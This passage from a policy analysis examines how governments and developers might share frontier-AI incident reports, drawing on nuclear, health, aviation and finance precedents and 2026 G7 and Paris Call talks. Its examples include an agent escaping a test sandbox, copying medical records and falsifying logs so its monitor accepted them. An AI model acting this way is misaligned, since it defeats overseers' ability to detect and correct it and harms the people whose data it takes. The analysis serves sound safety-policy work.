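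This episode is only indirect evidence about incident reports, because it concerned access to models and there is no public sign that the US government withheld a warning about an accident. But a request from one White House office interrupted the arrangement even though the two countries had unusually good conditions for sharing. In 2024 they had announced a partnership to exchange what the US Department of Commerce called "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had also given Britain's AI Security Institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which the institute credits for the success of its joint work with its American counterpart.

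The official's reason would apply at least as strongly to an incident report that revealed an unfixed flaw. Washington, like any other government, would want to protect its own networks before telling anyone else. An agreement could let the sender withhold technical details for a fixed number of days, provided it sent the bare alert at once.

Britain has since renewed an AI security partnership with Canada in October (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)) and signed a statement of intent with Norway in November. Both agreements provide for sharing knowledge about advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Neither can replace American cooperation, because the leading Western developers are in the US. If Britain learned of a danger through American testers, originator control might prevent it from telling Canada or Norway.

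### Splitting the report and labelling its parts

The easiest remedy is to write a short alert without secrets and a separate technical annex from the start, and to send the annex only to the few people who need it. Officials then don't have to censor a long report in the middle of an emergency.

SB 53 already has a rule that would suit the alert. A developer may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details from documents the law requires it to publish, such as its safety framework. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The sender of an alert could likewise write, "We have withheld the name of a software product because no fix exists." The recipient would know what was missing and could ask for it through a safer route.

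If developers may leave secrets out of a report, they could call anything embarrassing a secret. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data breach laws that exempted the theft of encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An authority that receives an AI incident report should therefore be able to check the reasons for each omission against the full version.

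Cybersecurity teams control the further spread of such documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains. The sender chooses a label:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
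| AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share a report more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. The protocol is thus a form of originator control in which the sender gives most of the permissions in advance. Its weakness is that it depends on trust, since the labels have no legal force and a recipient's freedom of information law may override them. Governments would also have to agree on what "organisation" means. An AMBER+STRICT report could reach hundreds of offices if the term covers the whole British state, but if it covers only the AI Security Institute, the institute couldn't warn the health service.

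The more offices that hold the annex, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose each office with a copy has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With *n* offices, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five offices, 33% for 40 and 87% for 200. The annex should therefore go only to the five offices that can act on it, while a useful alert can go to all 200, because a leak of the alert would do little harm.

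Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, favour adapting existing cybersecurity arrangements before creating new ones for AI. They discuss attacks by people using AI, which closely resemble ordinary hacking. The labels would work equally well for an agent that escapes by itself, since they depend only on how sensitive the information is.

### When to release the technical detail

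People who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell its maker privately and publish the details later, commonly after 90 days. The delay gives the maker time to write a fix, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the problem. This practice would work well for the isolation software in the example.

Keeping details secret until a flaw is fixed works less well when the flaw is in the AI model. Wei and Heim point out that engineers can patch a security hole, whereas a model's unsafe behaviour occurs with some probability and is hard to eliminate. If the developer may withhold the details until it has "fixed" an agent's tendency to falsify logs, it may never have to release them. A channel should therefore set a date for releasing details about a model's behaviour, and let the developer ask for an extension if it can show that publication would still help attackers more than defenders.

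The two kinds of information should also be shared on different schedules. Wei and Heim note that sharing vulnerabilities carries risks but that sharing safety hazards is critical to learning. Other developers should hear within days that an agent has deceived its monitor, even if they have to wait months to learn how.

### Limits on using a report for enforcement

A developer may worry more that a report will lead to a fine than that a rival will see it. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The US aviation regulator generally may not use reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System to punish the people who file them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

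A promise not to use a report against the developer that filed it is harder to keep across borders. Moran's bill would hold American authorities to that promise, but it could not bind the EU. If American authorities forwarded the report to the EU's AI Office, the office might use it as grounds to investigate and fine the developer. A sharing agreement would need its own clause allowing the recipient to use a report to protect people but not to penalise the developer. The recipient could still act on evidence it gathered independently.

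The objection to this clause is that penalties also prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite evidence that requiring companies to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. A complete amnesty would lose that benefit. A reasonable compromise would protect the contents of reports that arrive on time but give no protection to developers that report late or lie.

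### Custody by a third party

The aviation reporting system succeeds partly because the regulator handed it to NASA, the US space agency, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes identifying details from the reports. Governments could give AI incident reports to a similar custodian. It would hold the technical annexes, look for faults that recur in several countries, and ask the sender for permission before revealing anything to another member.

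Having a neutral body hold the reports is not enough to persuade companies to take part. NASA also runs a similar system for American railways. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined it, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information, so they might behave more like the railways.

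Anonymity would also be much weaker than in aviation, because so few companies train frontier models. Removing the developer's name from a report about an unreleased agent and a hospital in Osaka would hide little from anyone who follows the industry. A single store of unpatched flaws and dangerous capabilities would be an attractive target for spies. The custodian could lower that risk by keeping only the alerts and an index, and leaving each annex with the government that supplied it.

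### One event at three levels of detail

The table shows how the developer, or the American government, might write up the escape from the Californian test. The details are invented.

| Version | Text | Recipients | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open alert (CLEAR) | An AI agent under test got out of its isolated environment and copied an outside organisation's files. It falsified its logs to hide this. The developer has stopped the test. We have withheld the name of the software it escaped through because no fix exists. | Any government or developer, and the public | Check whether their own test environments have a route to the internet, and compare agents' logs with separate network records |
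| Restricted report (AMBER) | The above, plus: the names of the developer and the model; the name and affected versions of the isolation software; a setting that blocks the escape route; the internet addresses the agent used; about 9,000 medical records copied in Japan. | AI institutes, national cyber response teams, and operators of important systems that those teams advise | Change the setting, search their records for the same addresses, and ask developers in their country whether they use the software |
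| Technical annex (RED) | The above, plus: the steps that trigger the flaw; the agent's full record of actions; the tools it had; the finding that it needed 40 minutes and no human help; the reason the monitor accepted false logs. | Named engineers at the software's maker, and named testers at a few institutes | Write a fix, reproduce the escape, and find out whether other models can do the same |

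The open alert would help another developer most. It could prevent a second escape of the same type, but a hospital couldn't use it to identify which software to protect. The restricted report contains nearly everything that officials in London or Tokyo could act on in the first week. Once the software's maker has released a fix, the sender can relabel the product's name and the setting as CLEAR.

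Every version of the report omits three items. The developer should send the list of copied files directly to the hospital group, so that the group can inform its patients. Japanese police can request evidence through the usual procedures for legal assistance between countries. American officials can protect their informant by marking the restricted report as urgent without explaining why.

The annex would let the British institute test whether other companies' agents can also find the flaw and hide their tracks. The institute would also need access to those companies' models.

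## Do governments report their own failures when an agreement asks them to?

Governments usually report an accident that other countries can see. They are much less reliable when nobody abroad would notice, or when the failure involves their armed forces. Agreements on nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and air crashes have improved reporting by giving officials a contact to call, a deadline and a right to ask questions, but none can force a government to explain itself if it is determined not to.

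### The nuclear convention after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The outside world's first warning came from Sweden two days later, when workers at the Forsmark nuclear power station set off its radiation monitors. Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout* recounts that people had already left part of the site when it became clear that radiation had risen along the whole east coast. The national radiation institute heard about the readings at around 10 a.m., according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Chernobyl* (1986). Time magazine reported that Soviet officials insisted for six hours that nothing had happened, until a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m. The statement came almost 68 hours after the explosion.

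Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later. It needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and did so on 27 October 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a government to report an accident if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and if it has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another country's safety. The government must tell the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith" what happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" send the suspected cause, the weather forecast and the size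 of the release. Recipients may use the details freely unless the sender provided them in confidence. Every party must also name a contact point that is available at all hours.

The duty can begin before anyone is exposed to radiation, because a likely release is enough to trigger it. But reporting is voluntary for an accident whose effects will clearly stay within one country. Italy objected to this when it signed and wanted governments to report every accident, according to the declarations in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

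India objected that the Convention left out military accidents and nuclear weapons. The Convention's list of facilities includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which might cover a reactor in a submarine, but it doesn't mention weapons. India signed because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had given a "solemn assurance" that they would report all accidents. Britain declared that it would do so "in practice" for military facilities. In its declaration, listed by the IAEA, Egypt also relied on these assurances and described them as voluntary.

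Outsiders may learn little about a military accident. On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a Russian weapons test near the village of Nyonoksa killed five nuclear specialists. Within days, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data to the international body that watches for nuclear tests. Russia replied that sending the data was voluntary.

A country that suspects a breach has few remedies. The Convention allows for arbitration or a case before the International Court of Justice, but states can opt out of both, and the Soviet Union, the United States, China and France all did.

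### A radioactive cloud that no country claimed

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission not normally present in air. The IAEA asked European monitoring networks for their measurements and collected about 400 results, the highest from Romania on 30 September, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, concluded that the ruthenium could only have come from an uncontrolled release. It wrote in *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that no country had told the IAEA it was the origin, although the Convention requires the country of origin to do so.

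The IAEA listed only two reports from Russia, which showed little or no ruthenium. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency said it could not determine where the release had happened without facts from the country of origin. On 20 November, Russia's weather service announced that a station near the Mayak nuclear plant in the Urals had measured ruthenium at 986 times the usual level. The state nuclear company, Rosatom, still denied any incident, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017).

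A later analysis found that the Mayak plant was the most likely source, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) found that material from air filters was consistent with civilian nuclear work, which makes a military exemption hard to invoke. An international commission also investigated the release but reached no joint conclusion, to the regret of ENSREG, a group of European nuclear regulators.

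Russia has never accepted that the release was its own. It could also have argued that the cloud was too faint to have any safety significance abroad, and that it therefore had no duty to notify anyone. If the reporting threshold is based on harm to other countries, a reluctant government can make this argument even when its neighbours' instruments have recorded the release.

### Four questions about an outbreak

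The International Health Regulations require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks. Countries rewrote the regulations in 2005, after the 2003 SARS epidemic, and amended them in 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, and they took effect for most other countries that September.

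Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, are always notifiable. For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Answering "yes" to two of the questions is enough to require notification, so a cluster of unexplained pneumonia can qualify before anyone has identified the cause or counted many deaths. The questions leave room for judgement, but an official who decides against notifying has to answer "no" to at least three of them.

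The government has 24 hours to notify WHO, counted from its own assessment of the event, so a slow assessment can delay the notice. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the health department must first approve a notice, and for a listed disease the 24 hours run from confirmation of the case. The United States, India, New Zealand, Russia and Malaysia proposed a 48-hour limit on the assessment, according to a WHO compilation (2023), but countries did not add it to the article on notification. Under an annex, each government is expected to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, which is weaker than a duty to do so.

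WHO generally keeps a government's notice confidential from other countries, but this protection ends if, for example, WHO declares an international emergency, confirms that the disease has spread abroad or has evidence that the country cannot contain it. WHO must consult the government before sharing the notice. The rule gives the government some privacy while the facts are uncertain but, unlike simple originator control, doesn't let it veto a warning once others are in danger.

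### Questioning a silent government

WHO may assess reports from other sources, such as doctors and the press, without waiting for an official notice, and must then ask the government to verify them. The government has 24 hours to reply and to send what information it has. Other countries should tell WHO, within 24 hours if practicable, when they find infected travellers or contaminated goods that point to an outbreak elsewhere.

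This procedure produced the first official exchange about Covid-19. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day, which it could do without a formal notification. They replied on 3 January, late by the Regulations' standard but within days of the request.

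The same procedure failed in Tanzania. On 10 September 2019, WHO received unofficial reports that a person with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam. The government said it had no Ebola cases but did not share the test results and clinical details WHO had requested. On 21 September, WHO publicly reported that the government had not shared this information. The announcement warned other countries, but WHO had no way to obtain the patient's samples.

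The 2024 amendments strengthen this last resort slightly. If a government refuses WHO's offer to collaborate and the danger is great enough, WHO now "should" share what it knows with other countries. The earlier wording was "may".

### Air crashes and protected evidence

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets out how governments report and investigate air accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the Annex. It covers accidents that kill or seriously injure someone, badly damage an aircraft or leave it missing. It also covers "serious incidents", in which an accident was highly likely. A near-collision between two airliners therefore counts, even if nobody is hurt.

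The country where the event happened must notify, "with a minimum of delay", the countries where the aircraft is registered, where its operator is based, and where it was designed and built. It must also notify ICAO if the aircraft is above a certain size. Those countries can send representatives to join the investigation. A preliminary report is due within 30 days, and the final one within a year if possible.

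Annex 13 states that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. Investigators must keep cockpit recordings, witness statements and similar records from being used for other purposes, but a designated authority can release a record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations. Prosecutors and victims can still pursue a case with other evidence.

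Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner on 8 January 2020, which killed all 176 people on board, shows the limits of these rules. Iran promptly notified the countries entitled to take part in the investigation, as Annex 13 requires, but the crash could not have been hidden. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault. Iran admitted that its forces had fired at the aircraft by mistake only on 11 January, two days after Canada's prime minister said that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile. Investigators did not read the flight recorders until July.

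Even when governments share information about an accident, the response can fail to prevent another. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Indonesia published its preliminary report on schedule on 28 November. Boeing and the US regulator had already warned pilots about faulty sensor readings that could push the nose down. Airlines kept flying the aircraft, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019.

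### Finance has a form without a duty

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE is a common form for reporting cyberattacks, software failures and other disruptions at financial firms. It has around 100 fields, roughly half optional, covering the report, the incident, its impact and its closure. A firm can file a first version, update it and then complete it. The FSB supplies a machine-readable version so one authority's software can process a report written for another authority.

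FIRE does not require anyone to report. Each country decides whether to adopt it, which incidents count, how fast firms must file, who receives the report and who else may see it. For a bank that operates in both the EU and the United States, EU rules still allow at most 24 hours after it becomes aware of a major incident, and American rules allow 36 hours after it determines that it has a notifiable one. With FIRE, the bank could fill in the same fields for both reports.

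A common form does not help if nobody submits a report, as two bank thefts show. In February 2016, thieves used the SWIFT payment-messaging network to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. The bank did not tell the country's finance minister, who learned of the theft from the press about a month later. Thieves had taken about $12 million from an Ecuadorian bank by a similar method in January 2015, but SWIFT said that neither that bank nor the American bank that made the payments had reported the theft to it. Other banks therefore missed a warning that could have reached them a year before the larger theft.

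It is too early to say how much difference FIRE will make. Britain's financial regulators took its draft into account when they proposed new reporting rules in December 2024, which suggests that a common format can influence a country that is already writing such rules.

### The four systems side by side

| | Nuclear | Health | Aviation | Finance (FIRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Actual or likely release that could affect another country's safety | Listed disease, or "yes" to two of four questions | Accident, or serious incident with a high probability of one | Left to each country |
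| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | Minimum delay; preliminary report in 30 days | Left to each country |
| Recipient | Countries at risk and the IAEA | WHO | Countries of registry, operator, design and manufacture; ICAO for larger aircraft | The firm's own authorities |
| Confidentiality | Free use, unless the sender provides details in confidence | WHO withholds the notice until the danger meets set conditions | Protects investigation records, subject to a balancing test | Left to each country |
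| Case | No country claimed the 2017 ruthenium release | China answered WHO within two days in January 2020 | Iran reported the 2020 crash at once but denied its cause for three days | Bangladesh's central bank kept its 2016 theft from the finance minister |

### Why governments keep quiet

An official who reports a failure may lose their job or embarrass a minister. Staying silent delays the blame, or avoids it altogether if nobody finds out. The governor of Bangladesh's central bank resigned soon after the theft of the bank's funds became public.

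Honest reporting can also harm a whole country. South Africa told WHO on 24 November 2021 about the coronavirus variant later named Omicron, and within days Britain, the United States and many other countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that these countries were punishing South Africa for being good at detecting new variants. The Regulations require a government to justify restrictions that go beyond WHO's advice, but WHO cannot lift those restrictions. This gives a government that finds a new variant a reason to hesitate before reporting it.

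A third reason is that a report can expose a weakness. A government that describes an accident at a weapons site may tell its rivals how the weapon works.

The main pressure on governments to report their failures is the chance of discovery, because a government caught hiding a failure has to answer for both the failure and the concealment. Reciprocity also helps. A country that builds aircraft wants to hear about crashes abroad, so it has a reason to be open about crashes at home. Governments that report may also be offered help. WHO must offer to collaborate when it learns of a possible international emergency, and when governments adopted a convention on notification of nuclear accidents, they also adopted one on assistance.

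In a simple model, let *D* be the harm to a government from disclosing a failure, *H* the value of the help that disclosure brings, *S* the extra penalty for concealment and *p* the probability that outsiders discover the failure. A government that considers only these factors will report if *D* − *H* is less than *p*(*D* + *S*). For example, if *D* is 10, *H* is 1 and *S* is 5, it will report only if the probability of discovery is above 60%.

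If the probability of discovery is 10%, as it might be for a failure inside a laboratory, the penalty for concealment would have to rise from 5 to more than 80 before reporting became the better choice, or the loss from disclosure would have to fall from 10 to about 1.6. The numbers are invented, and real officials don't decide this way, but the model shows why threats work poorly when discovery is unlikely. In such cases, protecting those who report is more realistic.

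### What changed behaviour

Outside detection has the clearest record of getting governments to admit failures. It forced the Soviet statement in 1986 and preceded Iran's admission in 2020. But in 2017, Russia denied an accident even though instruments all over Europe had recorded the ruthenium. Detection makes it hard to deny that something happened, but the cause and place may remain in dispute.

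WHO's right to question governments also helped. China replied within days in January 2020, and even Tanzania's refusal to answer was useful information once WHO published it. A right to ask works best when the organisation may tell others that it received no answer.

Legal duties alone have done less. The ruthenium release probably came from a country that was required to report it if it met the threshold, and no court was likely to hear a complaint. But the French regulator could cite the duty as a standard, and officials inside a reluctant government can use it to argue for openness. These effects are real but hard to measure, because a government that reports an accident seldom reveals whether it would have kept quiet without the treaty.

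The effect of protecting evidence is similarly hard to assess. A survey of physicians cited by Wei and Heim suggests that this safeguard may make pilots and engineers more candid, but the safeguard did not protect investigators from political pressure after Iran's missile strike. The one feature FIRE provides is a common form, which makes reports easier to compare but gives institutions no reason to report failures they would otherwise withhold.

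### Detecting a failure inside a laboratory

Other countries can detect radiation that drifts across their borders and infections that travelers bring in. If an AI model deceives its developer's monitors or its weights are stolen, there may be no trace outside the company, and another government can't install a sensor for such an event. This is the greatest weakness of the analogy with nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, because the prospect of detection abroad is the pressure that has worked best to make governments report them.

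The difference is smaller once an agent leaves the laboratory. Hugging Face detected the July attack on its own servers, and Transluce found attempts on government websites from outside. But Services Australia missed the intrusion into its Medicare portal, so victims do not always notice an attack. Cloud companies, auditors, security researchers and employees could notice different parts of a failure.

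Aviation offers some evidence that overlapping reports help. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. An AI channel could accept similar reports from outsiders and use them, as WHO does, to question the developer's home government.

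A lack of reports from a government would be weak evidence that no incidents had occurred. Abraham and colleagues, who adapt methods from public health to AI incidents, call their first phase "no evidenced occurrence" and warn against reading it as evidence of safety. A country may report no loss of control because its developers are careful or because it has no way to learn about incidents inside them.

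The Soviet government ran Chernobyl, and Iran's own forces fired the missile, but private companies build most frontier models. A government may find it easier to report a company's failure than its own. This advantage shrinks if officials regard the company as a national asset or use its models for defence, and disappears if the company never tells them about the failure. By contrast, governments can usually learn of health and nuclear events through hospitals and inspectors that already answer to them.

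### Few developers and short-lived models

An air-safety investigator can recommend a repair that protects an aircraft type for decades. A frontier model may have a successor within months, so a final report that arrives a year after an incident could describe a system that nobody uses. Aviation's deadlines would be too slow for AI, but aviation's practice of issuing urgent recommendations before the final report would still be useful.

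Investigators should also describe the fault in a way that stays useful after the model is replaced. Companies often reuse training methods and test environments, so replacing a model may not remove the fault. For example, "The test environment trusted a server that had internet access" could help other developers for years, long after "Version 4 escaped through a package server" has stopped being useful.

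Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so governments would need contacts at only those companies, and one warning could quickly reach most of the people able to act on it. But the few countries that host these developers would send most of the reports and receive little in return. Reporting is more reciprocal in aviation because almost every country has airlines and airspace. Countries without frontier AI developers could offer something else, such as evidence from damaged systems or a promise not to punish a prompt warning with sudden trade restrictions.

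### Rules that could carry over to AI

A permanently staffed contact point and a short first notice are the easiest features to copy, because neither depends on how an accident spreads.

WHO's two-yes rule could be a better trigger than confirmed harm. An AI version could keep the first two questions, ask whether the event affects another country, and replace travel and trade with the chance that other developers' models have the same fault. Here is how it might treat four events:

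| Event | Could the harm be serious? | Unusual or unexpected? | Does it affect another country? | Could the fault recur elsewhere? | Notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal intrusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model falsifies logs during internal use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A routine outage cuts off a chatbot in several countries | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A recruitment system unlawfully rejects one applicant | No | No | No | Yes | No |

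The rule would cover both events that most current laws handle badly, and exclude the outage. Its weak point is the word "unusual". If agents broke out of tests every week, officials might stop calling breakouts unusual, although their frequency would be a reason for more concern. The Medicare intrusion would still qualify because it affected another country and the fault could recur. The falsified logs would also qualify if officials thought the possible harm was serious.

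Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes notifies the country that designed it. Similarly, if a hospital in Kenya traced an intrusion to an American AI agent, Kenya could notify the United States and invite it to help investigate. When only the developer can see a failure, the developer's government has to notify the countries that may be at risk. An AI agreement would need to cover both cases, since either government may be the first to know.

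Military systems will probably remain outside any such duty, as nuclear weapons did in 1986. The ruthenium release also suggests that an agreement should leave less room to argue about the threshold. An AI agreement could require a government to issue a short notice whenever another government gives it credible evidence that an agent came from a developer in its country, even if it disputes the harm. It might still deny everything, but it would have to do so in writing, and other governments could compare the denial with their own records.

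## What have the G7 and other governments agreed about sharing reports?

In 2026, governments repeatedly endorsed sharing information about serious AI incidents, but none of their joint texts specifies who must tell whom, or how soon. France proposed a G7 group for this, but the United States would not commit to it. In November, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which supports early warnings but sets up no system for sending them.

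### France's attempt to create a G7 group

The G7 is the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, and the EU also takes part. France held the presidency in 2026 and began with modest aims. After digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, France was to open talks on making AI risk assessments easier to compare, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities*. The talks would include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI.

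At the Evian summit in June, G7 leaders promised to coordinate more closely on advanced AI. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports. They also wanted financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about the risks, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). That request concerned the safety of banks more than accidents at AI developers.

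The proposals became more ambitious after the breakouts that developers disclosed in July. Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, met her G7 counterparts twice, in September and October. She asked them to commit to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe report.

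Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had talked to his G7 counterparts that day about a "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release (BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested modelling such a body on the Financial Stability Board, which developed the common form for incidents at financial firms.

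The October meeting was held online on the 20th, and the United States took part. France then issued a chair's statement summarizing the discussion. In it, France recorded a need for G7 members to coordinate how they identify risks and incidents and share information about them, but listed the high-level group only as one of several options that members had been able to consider. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) is the fullest account and draws on the Japanese government's translation.

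The chair's statement also favours building on existing work over creating a new institution. Besides the OECD and the testing network, it lists international standards bodies and the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which developers describe their own practices.

A footnote lists four G7 channels that already deal with parts of the problem: a digital and technology working group, a cybersecurity working group, a group of cyber experts from financial authorities, and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which is part of the foreign ministries' track. A single incident could concern all four. If an agent broke into a large bank, the cyber agencies would want the technical traces it left, the financial authorities would want to know whether payments still worked, and the diplomats might have to call the developer's government. The digital ministry might be the only one with a contact at the developer.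 According to the chair's statement, the high-level group's main purpose is to connect these channels, including when something serious is developing fast.

Some news reports made the outcome sound firmer than it was. Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the ministers agreed to strengthen cooperation and discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks involving advanced AI, but the discussion did not commit any of them to such reporting.

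### Why Washington would not join

Le Hénanff told the French Senate that the United States wanted to follow its own approach. She said it was not ready to join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its assessment.

An anonymous White House official described the French proposal to Politico Europe as a vaguely defined framework and said the administration was concerned about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official also said that government and industry already work together in President Trump's Super Intelligence Force.

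The complaint about vagueness has some basis. Le Hénanff described a group that would test models and share incident information, while the chair's statement describes one that would coordinate existing G7 groups. Testing requires engineers and access to unreleased models, whereas coordination mainly requires officials with the right contacts. Washington was also harder to persuade on testing than on incident sharing, since in September it had blocked British testing of new American models. France might have had a better chance if it had proposed incident sharing alone.

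The objection to bureaucracy is less convincing for incident sharing. The G7 already has four channels, and appointing a duty officer in each country who could pass a warning to all four would add little administration. The US government may also have hesitated because it would send most of the warnings and receive few, though neither account mentions this.

France intended to return to the talks in December, the last month of its presidency. The American assessment is probably the Super Intelligence Force's review, whose recommendations are not due until February 2027, after France's presidency ends. By then the United States will hold the G7 presidency and have the most influence over whether the subject stays on the agenda.

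In the meantime, Le Hénanff said that France would pursue the matter in Europe with help from INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and safety, and Inria, a public research institute. The G7's finance ministers have a more practical plan. According to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026), Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 16 October that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, but officials have not announced a date. If the exercises include a frontier incident, they could show whether officials know whom to call.

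### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Support for shared reporting was broader outside the G7. On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It calls on governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). It also calls on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models reach certain levels of capability.

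Leaders of 20 countries, including Australia, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and the EU supported the statement, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the initial list. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and creates no agency. The statement shows that many governments want to receive incident reports, but few of them have a leading developer whose incidents they could report to others.

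### What the Paris Call promises

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November, in Paris and by video. The resulting Paris Call has three commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. The information-sharing commitment comes closest to describing a sharing channel. The table compares its wording, as given in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), with what an official would need to know to use it.

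| Question | Wording of the Call | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Which events? | "Serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other "material precursor signals of serious harm" | What counts as serious, as a control incident or as a material signal |
| Who tells whom? | Companies and governments, governments among themselves, and AI companies among themselves | Which office receives a warning, and whether countries that have not signed get one |
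| How soon? | "Timely" | Any deadline, and the moment from which it runs |
| In what terms? | Signatories see value in aligning how they classify incidents | The categories and severity levels |
| Through what system? | Rapid alert systems that build on existing incident response, including in cybersecurity | Who runs them, who pays and how they protect secrets |
| What happens next? | Signatories see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help | Who explores this, and by when |

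In the Call, the signatories "are committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning in general, but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on classification and passing on timely information. The French presidency presented the result more favourably. Its communiqué said the participants would study creating a dedicated mechanism, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the Call leaves open whether such a mechanism would be useful.

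The text's greatest strength is the range of events it covers. A "precursor signal" could be a near miss, and a control incident need not have hurt anyone. A developer could therefore warn others about stolen weights that nobody has used yet, or about a model that falsified its logs during internal use. Neither the EU's law nor the American state laws clearly cover both events.

The Call would change little without further rules, as the Medicare intrusion shows. OpenAI has signed the Call, and an agent that enters a government portal without permission has caused a control incident in any ordinary sense. But the Call contains no Australian contact and no deadline, and Australia was not among the initial signatories. OpenAI could still have emailed the same public mailbox after the same 30 days and argued that this was timely.

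Two of the Call's other promises could bring incidents to light. Governments commit to offering secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This commitment is firmer than the wording on alerts, and it could reveal events that a company has decided not to report. Developers should also have reporting lines that protect their own researchers. The Call also provides for a public repository, but it would hold non-sensitive results of model evaluations rather than incident reports.

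### Six governments and ten companies

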